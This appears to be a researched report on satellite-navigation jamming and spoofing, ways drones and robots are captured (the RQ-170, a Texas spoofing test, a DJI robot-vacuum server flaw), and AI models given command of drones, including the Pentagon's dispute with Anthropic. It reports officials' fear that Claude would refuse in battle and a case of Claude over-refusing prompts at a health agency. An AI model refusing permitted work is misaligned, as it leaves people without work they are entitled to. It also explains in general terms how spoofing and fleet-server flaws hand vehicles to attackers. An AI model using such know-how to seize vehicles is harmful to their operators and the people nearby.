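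The war made the interference much worse. Windward, a shipping intelligence firm, counted more than 1,100 affected ships on the first day, 28 February 2026. Hunt reports that Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 ships and 1,735 separate events by 3 March, most of them lasting three to four hours. The firms must have used different methods, since Windward counted more ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence did in four. Lloyd's List Intelligence also found that daily events nearly doubled, from 350 to 672.

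It is less clear how bad the jamming was later in the year. Lee Willcox-Jones told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). The newspaper calls him an expert, while the UK Parliament's witness list gives his post as senior business development manager at Satellite Applications Catapult, which promotes the space industry. His figure makes sense only if it covers the wider Gulf, where many ships were waiting at anchor. *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from UKMTO, the British naval office that collects reports from merchant ships, counted only 1,450 full transits of the strait between 28 February and early August, or about nine a day. The count missed ships that had switched off their tracking signals, but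 probably not hundreds a day.

In August, UKMTO said interference reports were still below their March peak and that physical attacks were the greater concern. Reports can fall because there is less jamming, or because fewer ships are present and their captains no longer bother to report it. The National says 98 percent of the world's recorded jamming events are in the Gulf. Given the number of flights affected over the Baltic, that figure probably counts only ships.

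Iran is the main suspect but not the only one. In The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*, analysts at Starboard Maritime Intelligence say the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might also be interfering with signals to protect themselves from satellite-guided weapons. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, calls interference an "easy, straightforward shield" against drones. According to Traficom, this interference can disrupt ships and aircraft several hundred kilometres away. The ships and airliners in these statistics are therefore mostly bystanders, and a drone flying towards a defended site probably meets much stronger interference.

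### Inertial navigation

An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation and adds up the results to estimate how far the vehicle has moved and in which direction. It uses no outside signals, so nobody can jam it or feed it a false signal by radio. But any error it makes carries over into all its later estimates.

Suppose that an accelerometer reads too high by a constant 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of the pull of gravity. The error in speed grows steadily with time, and the error in distance is

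½*at*²,

where *a* is the acceleration error and *t* the time. After ten minutes, or 600 seconds, the estimate is 180 metres out. After an hour, it is about 6.5 kilometres out. Six times as long gives 36 times the error, so inertial navigation that works well for a short flight can be useless on a long one.

The formula treats the ground as flat. A high-quality system tracks which way is down as it moves round the Earth, which limits the error. When its estimated position drifts from the true one, its estimate of "down" tilts slightly, and part of gravity registers as a small false acceleration that pulls the estimated position back. With perfect gyroscopes, the same accelerometer would give a position error of only about 800 metres after an hour.

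Cheap drones don't have such gyroscopes, and errors in the ones they do have usually matter more than accelerometer errors. If the system's estimate of "down" is wrong by a tenth of a degree, it counts part of gravity as a sideways acceleration 17 times as large as the one in the example. A gyroscope that drifts by one degree an hour would put the position about 1.7 kilometres out after ten minutes, and those in cheap drones often drift faster. Units accurate enough to navigate alone for hours can cost many times as much as a small drone.

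Over a few seconds, though, even a modest system is very accurate. The one in the example would be off by 5 centimetres after ten seconds. A drone can therefore fly through a brief gap in reception, and it can also use the inertial system to check the satellite position. If that position jumps 10 kilometres in a second and the accelerometer measured no such movement, the software can reject it. The check becomes less reliable as inertial errors build up.

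A winged drone can also use its airspeed and compass heading to estimate its position. The error then grows in proportion to time rather than to the square of time, but the drone has to estimate the wind. If its wind estimate is wrong by 2 metres a second, its position estimate will be off by 1.2 kilometres after ten minutes and 7.2 kilometres after an hour.

### Cameras and maps

A drone can measure its speed with a downward-facing camera, from how fast the ground moves across the image. It also needs to know its height, because the same movement in the image means twice the speed at twice the height. In good conditions, the error in its estimated position might be 1 percent of the distance flown, or 100 metres in 10 kilometres. Over the 2,000 kilometres that a Shahed can fly, a 1 percent error would be 20 kilometres.

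Matching the camera image to a stored map or satellite photograph is more useful on long flights. A successful match gives the drone its position on the map, which removes the error it has built up. Tomahawk missiles used an early version of this, and Russia's V2U can navigate from its own camera images. The method fails in fog or low cloud, and in darkness unless the drone carries a heat camera. Snow can hide the features it matches, shelling can remove them, and open water has none. It also needs recent images of the route, which are harder to get deep inside enemy territory than close to the front.

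A drone can find its position by matching terrain heights, even in darkness or cloud. A radar altimeter measures the drone's height above the ground, and a barometer gives its height above sea level. The difference is the height of the land, which the software compares with a stored map as the drone flies. This is easier over hills than over flat steppe or the sea, where there is little to compare. Defenders can in principle detect the radar.

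Magnetic navigation could fill some of these gaps. Rocks in the Earth's crust make its magnetic field slightly stronger in some places than in others, so a drone can estimate its position by measuring the field with a sensitive magnetometer and comparing the readings with a map. The method works at night and over the sea, and it is very hard to jam from far away because an artificial magnetic field weakens very quickly with distance. But the variations are small, often less than a hundredth of the total field, and the drone's own motors and wiring can hide them. They also fade with height, and many regions lack good maps. The method is still mostly in trials.

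### Better antennas and signed signals

Other engineers try to keep satellite signals usable despite jamming. Some antennas receive only from above, because satellites are overhead and most jammers are on the ground. More advanced antennas have several elements and combine their signals so that they receive almost nothing from the jammer's direction. The number of elements limits how many directions an antenna can block, so several jammers in different places are harder to resist than one. According to Jacobs, Raytheon UK sells an anti-jam system about the size of a puck, and Russia reportedly fits many of its Shaheds with antennas of this kind.

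Traficom recommends receivers that use several frequencies and satellite systems, so that interference with one does not stop navigation. This works against a jammer that covers a narrow range of frequencies, but gives less protection when interference affects several systems at once, as ships reported in October 2025. The European Union also plans to add satellites in low orbits, according to TRT World. Their signals can be much stronger on arrival because the satellites are nearer, but a powerful jammer would still block them at close range.

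Authentication helps against spoofing. Since July 2025, Galileo has added a cryptographic signature to its free public signal, so a suitable receiver can check that the navigation data came from the satellite. The United States and other operators encrypt their military signals, which makes them hard for outsiders to forge. Signatures do not prevent jamming. A rebroadcast signal can also still mislead a receiver, because its signature remains valid but it arrives late, and the receiver calculates its position from arrival times. Careful timing checks make this harder.

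### Under water

A submerged vehicle cannot receive satellite signals, so it determines its position before it dives and then estimates its own movement. On a mission that lasts days, inertial navigation alone would soon build up a large position error, so most underwater vehicles that work near the bottom also measure their speed over the seabed.

A Doppler velocity log measures the vehicle's speed over the seabed. It sends pulses of sound down at an angle, usually in four directions, and measures the pitch of the echoes. When the vehicle moves forwards, echoes from ahead come back slightly higher and echoes from behind slightly lower. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, the change is about one part in a thousand. The system adds up speed only once to get distance, so a constant error in speed makes the position error grow in proportion to time.

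Suppose the log misjudges speed by 0.2 percent and the vehicle's heading is wrong by a tenth of a degree. After an hour at walking pace, or 5.4 kilometres, the speed error puts the vehicle's estimated position off by about 11 metres along its track, and the heading error puts it off by about 9 metres to the side. The combined error is about 14 metres. After a day, it would be about 340 metres. The table compares this with the other simple estimates.

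| Method and error | After ten minutes | After an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer alone, 0.001 m/s² too high | 180 m | 6.5 km |
| Airspeed and compass, wind misjudged by 2 m/s | 1.2 km | 7.2 km |
| Speed through the water, unknown current of 0.25 m/s | 150 m | 900 m |
| Speed over the seabed, errors of 0.2 percent and 0.1° | 2 m | 14 m |

The log works only within tens or hundreds of metres of the seabed, depending on the instrument. Much of the ocean is several kilometres deep, and a vehicle midway down can measure its speed through the water but not the speed of the current. An unknown current of 0.25 metres a second would move it more than 20 kilometres in a day.

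The usual remedy is to surface and take a satellite position. Ocean gliders often do this every few hours. The difference between a glider's predicted and actual surfacing positions also reveals the average current, which improves the position estimate for its next dive. Surfacing takes time and energy, and an antenna above the water can reveal a military vehicle. Near a harbour or a worksite, operators can instead place sound beacons at known positions, though these cover only a small area. Sound travels only 1.5 millimetres in a microsecond, so a clock error that would ruin a satellite position hardly matters.

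Surfacing for a satellite position doesn't help much where someone is jamming or spoofing the signals, as in parts of the Baltic and the Gulf. After a vehicle has followed the seabed for an hour, its own estimate of its position should be off by only metres, so its software can reject a satellite position that is kilometres away. If it has drifted across deep water for several days, the estimate may well be off by tens of kilometres, and the software could not easily tell a false satellite position from the correction it needs.

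### How much each kind of vehicle depends on satellites

Makers publish little about their backup systems, so these judgements come mostly from how each vehicle navigates and how long it travels.

| Vehicle | If satellite signals fail | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a pilot | Pilot carries on by camera | Low |
| Camera quadcopter, such as a Mavic | Pilot can usually fly it back, but automatic return fails | Moderate with a pilot, high without |
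| Basic Shahed | Continues with a growing error | High |
| V2U and other drones with camera navigation | Can continue over recognisable ground | Low in good visibility |
| Reaper | Crew and inertial navigation keep it going | Moderate |
| Ocean glider | Keeps diving, but drifts with the current | High over days |
| Torpedo-sized vehicle near the seabed | Can finish a mission of several hours | Low for hours, moderate for days |
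| Extra-large submarine, such as the Orca | Drifts on long crossings of deep water | Moderate to high |

A Shahed one-way attack drone that flies to stored coordinates cannot detect that it is off target, so an error of a kilometre can make it hit a block of flats instead of a power station. Shaheds that carry cameras or a radio link to a pilot can correct the error at the end of the flight.

If several spoofed drones report that they are over the same airfield, the command software will show them there on its map. A person or an AI agent that assigns targets from that map may then send drones to attack things they cannot reach, or fail to notice that two drones are about to collide. The software can catch many of these errors if it compares the reported positions with radar or with the drones' own cameras.

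Armies have a strong reason to make their drones less dependent on satellites, because jamming is one of the few defences that can send many drones off course at once, and it costs little per drone. Jamming satellite signals has much less effect on a drone that navigates by camera. If that drone also has no control link, its own operators cannot call it back.

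## How a vehicle can be taken from its operator

News reports often say a drone has been hijacked when it flies on without a control link, even though nobody else has gained control of it. They use the same word when someone steers a drone off course or gets into the server behind thousands of them. The differences matter because one attacker may end up with a wrecked drone and another with access to every vehicle a company has sold. Here, capture means taking a vehicle's movement or commands away from its operator, whether or not the attacker can then use them. The table lists five events that people call hijacking.

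| Event | What fails | What the attacker gains | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the link | Control link | No steering | Every vehicle in range that uses the link |
| Misleading the sensors | Position sensing, sometimes the camera | Some influence over movement | Can disrupt many vehicles, but steer few |
| False commands | Control link, if it does not check the sender | Up to everything the operator can do | Usually one vehicle, more if they share a key |
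| Fleet capture | Command software, or a server or supplier behind it | Whatever the shared system can do | Many vehicles at once |
| Physical seizure | Protection of the machine itself | The hardware and anything stored in it | One vehicle, unless its secrets unlock others |

### Five events called hijacking

An attacker usually cuts the link by jamming the radio signal, and the vehicle then follows whatever fallback its owner chose. Someone who knows the fallback can predict the vehicle's next move but cannot choose a different one. A jammer affects only nearby drones, but a fault in a shared service can affect drones over a much wider area. On 24 July 2025, Starlink's satellite internet failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, which the company blamed on its own software. Robert Brovdi, the Ukrainian drone commander, said that the service had gone down along the entire front.

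An attacker can mislead a vehicle's sensors without interfering with its link to the operator. The false input is usually a satellite navigation signal, but *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a survey of attacks on drones, also lists false camera images and sound that makes motion sensors malfunction. The autopilot keeps working but corrects an error that does not exist. This gives the attacker some influence over where the vehicle goes, but no way to release a weapon or change the mission.

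A transmitter that gives every drone in range the same false position can scatter a group, but it cannot lead drones with different waypoints to the same place. Each autopilot steers from the false position towards its own next waypoint, so a drone whose waypoint is north of that position flies north, and one whose waypoint is to the east flies east.

If the control link does not check who sent a message, an attacker can send false commands and do most of what the operator can. The survey finds this weakness in drones that use MAVLink, a common message format for civil autopilots, without authentication. It classes the result as manipulation of the whole system, whereas satellite spoofing manipulates only navigation and jamming only disrupts it.

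Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, and authentication proves who sent it. In 2009, American forces discovered that militants in Iraq had downloaded live video from Predator drones, because the aircraft sent it unencrypted, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The militants could watch what the crew watched but could not steer the aircraft, so this was eavesdropping and involved none of the five events in the table.

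Fleet capture works through something that many vehicles share, such as a server, a supplier or a software update. The attacker doesn't have to go near any of the vehicles, and each link may carry only genuine messages from the proper server. In 2018 the security firm Check Point described a flaw at DJI, the Chinese maker of the Mavic, that DJI had already fixed. *Chinese Drone Giant DJI Fixed This Major Security Vulnerability* (Vanian, 2018) reports that the flaw could have let hackers steal personal data and even take control of fleets of drones. The article does not describe an actual attack.

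A harmful software update could do more than a false command because it could change the autopilot itself and remove the limits the owner set. It would also keep working after the vehicle lost its link.

Physical seizure happens when someone takes the vehicle after it crashes, lands or flies into a net, even if every control layer worked properly until then. Whoever holds it can copy its design and read any data that its makers did not protect. If it stores a key that also works on other drones, those could be captured too. Ukrainian analysts learned most of what they know about Russia's V2U drone from recovered units.

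Attackers can also combine spoofing with physical seizure. In 2019 Iranian forces seized the British tanker Stena Impero, and Lloyd's List Intelligence concluded that spoofing had probably led it into Iranian waters first. The ship had a crew, and Iran still needed troops to take it.

### The RQ-170 in Iran

In early December 2011, Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that the CIA used for reconnaissance. State television showed it almost whole, with a dent in the left wing and banners hiding the undercarriage. Iran clearly had the drone, but whether it captured it in flight is disputed.

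The most detailed Iranian claim comes from an engineer, quoted anonymously in The Christian Science Monitor, who said he was working on the captured drone's systems. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's links, which made it switch to autopilot, and then sent it false satellite signals. The drone landed itself near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside Iran, while its software calculated that it was at its home base in Afghanistan. He said the drone was damaged because the landing site and the base differed in altitude by a few metres, which made it hit the ground too hard.

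American officials said at first that they had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan, and President Obama later asked Iran to return it. They blamed a malfunction, as Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane* also reports, but did not explain how a drone could fall from high altitude and stay in one piece. Some officials said it had broken into three pieces, which Iran reassembled for the cameras. Another senior official considered the "virtually intact" aircraft a major puzzle. These accounts do not fit together well, which weakens the official denial.

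Outside experts also disagreed. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, thought the intact airframe ruled out an engine or navigation failure and pointed to either an electronic attack or a fault in the command system. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told The Christian Science Monitor that redirecting a drone in this way was "certainly possible". Satellite navigation specialists thought the technique could work but were not confident that Iran had used it (Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*). Jack Goldsmith, an American law professor, doubted the story and noted that one US official had called it "ludicrous" (Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*).

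One technical objection to the Iranian account is that a CIA drone should have used encrypted military signals, which are very hard to forge. Some experts have suggested that Iran jammed those signals and that the drone then fell back on unencrypted civil ones. That would work only if its designers had allowed it, which nobody outside the programme has confirmed.

The other objection is that the RQ-170 took its flight path mainly from its inertial navigation system, according to American aeronautical engineers. A good inertial system might be off by several kilometres after a few hours. The landing site was at least 225 kilometres from the base in Afghanistan, so the satellite and inertial estimates of position would have differed by dozens of times that error. The Iranian account holds only if the software relied on the satellite receiver anyway, or corrected the inertial estimate to match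 it.

No one has proven that Iran sent false signals, that the drone accepted them, or that Iran chose where it came down. The claim rests on one anonymous man on the Iranian side, which gained from it, and Iran has published no recording of the signals. The United States has published no flight data either, and in 2012 Inside GNSS, a satellite navigation magazine, still called the capture something of a mystery. The drone may instead have lost its link and come down uncontrolled. That explanation requires fewer assumptions, but it makes the good condition of the airframe hard to explain.

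Iran benefited from the seizure, whatever its cause. It later built similar drones, one of which Israel shot down in 2018. Israeli media reported that the design was largely based on the RQ-170. In 2011 the engineer said that his colleagues had developed their methods by studying less advanced American drones that Iran had captured or shot down earlier, so those drones may have helped Iran go after later ones.

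### The University of Texas test

The Iranian claim led a team at the University of Texas to ask how hard it would be to do the same to a drone that used civil signals. The Department of Homeland Security invited the team to try it at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the result. The target was the team's own unaltered Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long, similar to those police forces used.

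The helicopter hovered on autopilot about 60 feet above the ground. From a hilltop more than half a kilometre away, the team sent false signals that its receiver accepted in place of the real ones. When the false signals showed the helicopter drifting, the autopilot flew the opposite way to correct it. In the last three demonstrations, the signals showed the helicopter rising, so it dropped towards the ground.

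The helicopter dropped even though it measured its height with an altimeter, because its software also used the satellite receiver's figure for vertical speed. A second sensor therefore protects a drone only to the extent that its software relies on that sensor rather than on the satellite receiver.

The team had short-term control of the helicopter in all three dimensions, but did not report flying it along a route or landing it at a chosen place. Once the false signals had taken over, the autopilot no longer responded to the helicopter's true position, so a person had to do so, and needed to know that position constantly to within metres. A safety pilot stood by to stop the helicopter from drifting out of control. The team concluded that an attacker could easily make a drone crash but would find precise control difficult. Precise control would also require a good model of the drone's autopilot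 and a good guess about where it was trying to go.

The test supports the Iranian story less than headlines at the time implied. It showed that an attacker could take control of a drone through a civil receiver, but the team knew its own aircraft, stood close to it and took control while it was hovering. Iran would have had to do this to an unfamiliar aircraft with better navigation. The engineer's version needed less steering, though, because he said that the drone's own software had carried out the landing. Shepard and colleagues themselves called the Iranian claims "highly questionable".

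A year later, the same group sent false signals to a large yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, and changed its course. The students were on board with their equipment. A yacht is slower than a helicopter and cannot fall, so the person sending the signals has much more time to correct mistakes. The same would be true of an uncrewed boat.

Todd Humphreys, who led the team, testified to Congress in July 2012, a month after the helicopter test. In *Taking It to the House* (2012), an excerpt from that testimony, he said that a device like his was beyond the average hacker but that new tools were bringing spoofing within reach of ordinary criminals. He wanted a rule requiring spoof-resistant navigation on commercial drones above 18 pounds, which would not have covered his own helicopter, at about 10 pounds. Since then, many ships in the Gulf have reported false positions, which suggests that the difficulty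 of spoofing no longer stops states. Those reports are evidence of disrupted navigation, but they don't show that anyone steered the ships.

### Nearly 7,000 robot vacuums

The clearest public case of someone gaining access to a whole fleet involves robot vacuum cleaners. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new DJI Romo with a games controller, so he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted the robot's token, a digital key that proved he was entitled to its data. The servers accepted the token and also sent him data from thousands of other people's robots.

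In February 2026, Sean Hollister of The Verge, a technology news site, watched a demonstration by Azdoufal. His report also appears as Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Counting DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, he could reach over 10,000 devices. Hollister gave him the serial number of a colleague's robot vacuum in another country. Azdoufal correctly reported that it was cleaning the living room with 80 percent battery left, then produced an accurate floor plan of the home.

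Azdoufal said that he could also steer other people's robots and look and listen through them, and that he had tested this with a friend. Hollister did not see this. DJI had already restricted the access by the day of the demonstration, and Azdoufal could not drive the colleague's robot or see through its camera. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* credits him with "control" of 6,700 machines, which overstates the evidence. The demonstration proved that one key could read data from thousands of robots. Given what he reported, the key could probably have moved them all too, but he never tried.

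Kumari explains in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* that encryption protected messages between the robots and the servers, but the servers did not limit what a person could reach after logging in. It was like a hotel where the locks work but every guest's key card opens every room.

DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw in a routine review in late January, that two independent researchers reported it later, and that it found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. DJI told The Verge that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions".

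DJI's first fix, on 8 February, missed some of its servers, and the company completed a second on 10 February. About half an hour before the reporter watched thousands of robots appear on a map, DJI had told him the problem was solved. By the next morning, Azdoufal had lost access even to his own robot. Owners didn't have to install anything, because DJI could fix all the robots at once through the central servers that had exposed them. According to SlashGear, DJI later paid a $30,000 reward to a researcher, apparently Azdoufal.

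DJI now advertises end-to-end encryption for the Romo in *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*. In principle, this should prevent anyone at the server from reading the robot's video. It would not by itself stop the server from passing on a command from the wrong person, so the robot also has to check who sent each command.

Azdoufal meant no harm, but in 2024 hackers took over robot vacuums made by another company, Ecovacs, and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse, according to The Verge. A robot vacuum can do little more damage than that, but the same fault at a company that made delivery drones would be far more serious.

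### What encryption protects

Armies can encrypt their signals, keep their command systems off the public internet and have soldiers arm each weapon by hand. These measures work against different events, and none works against all five.

Encryption does not prevent jamming. One official said crews lost Reapers in the Iran war when links failed, but the cause of those failures is not public. Encryption works much better against forged signals and commands, if it includes authentication. Humphreys contrasted open civil signals with military ones that are, in FlightGlobal's words, "spoof-proof", while Densmore called even combat-grade receivers very susceptible to manipulation. They probably meant different attacks, since encryption prevents forgery but not jamming or rebroadcasting real signals.

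The Texas result therefore applies well to military drones with civil satellite receivers, but poorly to an aircraft like the RQ-170. Armies have many drones with civil receivers because they build small drones from commercial parts and lose them by the thousand. The result does not apply to FPV drones like Jajcay's, which had no satellite receiver to spoof.

Expensive military drones also sometimes lack the protection they should have. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the US military had known since the Bosnian war in the mid-1990s that others could intercept its unencrypted drone video. The military was still working to encrypt the streams in 2009, after finding days of recorded footage on militants' laptops.

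### Separate networks and many users

The Romo case applies only partly to military systems. DJI's servers had to accept connections from customers around the world, so anyone who bought a robot held a valid key. A military command network admits far fewer people, which makes a large difference to an attacker without a login, who would first have to get in.

A separate network gives much less protection against someone who already has a login. The servers let genuine users reach too much, and separating the network does not correct that. If a military server had the same fault, a dishonest soldier, or anyone who had stolen a soldier's password, could reach every crew's drones from inside the network. Ukraine's Delta system would be a more attractive target than most because so many crews rely on it. There is no public evidence that Delta has this fault. Whether it does depends on how its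 developers assign permissions, which they don't publish.

Separation from the internet can also fail without anyone noticing at first. In October 2011, two months before Iran obtained the RQ-170, news reports revealed that a virus had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where American crews fly drones remotely. Air Force officials said that pilots had kept control of their aircraft throughout, and nobody has established a connection with the RQ-170. But the virus had reached computers that supported drone operations and should have been inaccessible from the open internet.

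Many soldiers do not use a military network. Both sides in Ukraine fly DJI consumer camera drones. Unless a crew keeps the drone and its app offline or replaces the software, the army depends on DJI's servers as a private customer would. SlashGear reports that in 2017 the US Army ordered its units to stop using DJI drones and remove the company's apps and storage media because Army research had found vulnerabilities.

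### Arming by hand

Manual arming limits what an attacker can do with a captured fleet. Robot vacuums sit on their chargers, connected to the internet and ready to move, so a single command could start thousands of them. Most small attack drones stay in boxes until a crew connects a battery, fits the explosive and removes a safety device. An attacker who got into the server behind 7,000 of these drones could not launch one from its box. The attacker might still steal video, ground the drones or corrupt their settings, all of which would matter in a battle.

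The protection ends once the crew has armed and launched the drone. A false command or a false position could then send it, with its live warhead, to the wrong place. A Reaper can stay in the air with missiles under its wings for a day at a time. On larger aircraft, the crew usually has to take further steps to release a weapon, so an attacker who only misled the navigation would not control the missiles. An attacker who controls the movement of a one-way drone needs nothing more, because the aircraft itself is the weapon.

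Arming a drone by hand also doesn't protect against software that somebody changed before delivery. The crew would arm the drone for its own mission and launch it, and the changed software would then take control of it. To catch this, an army has to check the software before it reaches the crew, which is hard when it buys millions of drones from hundreds of small suppliers. Using varied software across the fleet helps a little, since a bad update would reach only the drones that run that software.

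Removing the control link prevents an attacker from sending the vehicle false commands during flight. The late V2U variants, which had no external communications equipment, seem to have been built that way. Removing the link also prevents the crew from correcting a wrong target, whether they or an attacker caused the error.

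## AI systems that are given command of drones

Armies also give up control of drones on purpose, by letting software do work that staff used to do. Between an intelligence report and a strike, general-purpose AI can summarise reports, propose targets, turn a spoken order into instructions for vehicles, and divide tasks among the vehicles. How much control people keep depends on what they still approve at each step, and on whether they have enough time and information to refuse.

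### From report to strike

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the US military's uses of Claude. Palantir's marketing videos show a language model answering questions about enemy troops and their movements, according to a book excerpt by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield on Literary Hub. An analyst reads a model's summary and decides whether to rely on it, but nobody formally approves it, and this gives little protection against omissions. If the model leaves out a report that a clinic has moved into a warehouse, the analyst will see nothing wrong with the summary.

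Maven lists possible targets, and a person decides whether to strike them. Steckler reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. That is far below the 5,000 a day that an official credited to Maven with Claude, so finding targets probably no longer limited the number of strikes. Pilots told Steckler they waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The rules of engagement largely determine that wait, so commanders can shorten it without new software.

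The Palantir videos also include a plain-language order, "task the MQ9 to capture footage of this area". To carry it out, software has to determine which aircraft to send, which area to film and for how long. An order to strike requires more interpretation. If a commander says, "Watch the bridge and hit anything military that crosses after dark," the software must decide when dark begins and whether a pickup truck with men in the back is military. A person can approve the plan before the drones move, but a map with a circle round the bridge would not show how the software would classify the truck.

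Swarm software such as Hivemind already divides tasks among vehicles without a language model. A language model helps when a commander gives instructions that are hard to express as a formula, such as keeping two drones back in case a convoy turns north. People usually approve the plan as a whole, because checking every drone's task would use up the time that the software saved. In Ukrainian swarm attacks with Swarmer's software, a person also orders the attack.

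### A contest for spoken orders

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for "orchestrator" software. The software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by a whole fleet of vehicles of any make, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports that the aim is for any service member to give orders in plain English, without a trained pilot for each vehicle. NextGen Defense adds that the software must combine data to coordinate the fleet in real time.

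Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, said that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. He did not specify which actions a person would have to approve. In the same statement he called for greater speed to overwhelm adversaries. These aims conflict because a person needs time to understand what dozens of vehicles are doing.

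Elon Musk's companies entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Google withdrew on 11 February, although its proposal was among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. The contest pays for prototypes, so it is evidence of what the Pentagon wants rather than what its units use. The warfare group partly continues an earlier programme, Replicator, which promised thousands of autonomous vehicles within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline, according to Steckler.

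### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned the final decision to use force. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). People could still use Claude to help find targets that they then approved. In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop them, and it refused the day before. He then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems.

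Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run them and that the guardrails they need do not exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted. The company also argued that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose.

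The department said it didn't plan to use the permission it was demanding. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. It wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", and he called this a common-sense request that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Hegseth objected that a supplier was claiming "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

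Department officials also feared that Claude would refuse to cooperate during a battle and that people would die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic was worried about reliability too, but it feared that the model would attack wrongly.

The evidence for the department's fears was mixed. Claude had refused some prompts at a federal health agency in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that the company cannot change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, or see what users ask. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The objection to calling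 a company for permission is stronger, because a commander under attack could not wait for an answer. However, the call would have been needed only for the two banned uses.

Two courts ruled in opposite ways under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply-risk designation of the company (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Department of War cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law covered deception and subversion, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court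 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it. Neither court ruled on whether a language model is fit to control a weapon.

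The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that by November a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael made a narrower claim to CNBC on 20 November, saying that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. He also said that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications", a much broader ban than the two restrictions in the court's account.

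Steckler reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails that Anthropic had demanded. Limits on the Pentagon's use of those models in autonomous weapons therefore depend mainly on its own rules, which it can change.

### Language models steering robots

Tests of language models on civilian robots give some evidence about Amodei's claim that the models are not reliable enough. The table shows three well-known tests.

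| Test | Machine and tasks | Result | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan, Google, 2022 | Wheeled robot with one arm, 101 kitchen requests | Right plan in 84 percent, task done in 74 percent | Stopping after one of two objects, ignoring a "not" |
| Butter-Bench, Andon Labs, 2025 | Robot vacuum, household delivery tasks | Best model 40 percent, people 95 percent | Losing its bearings, planning routes badly |
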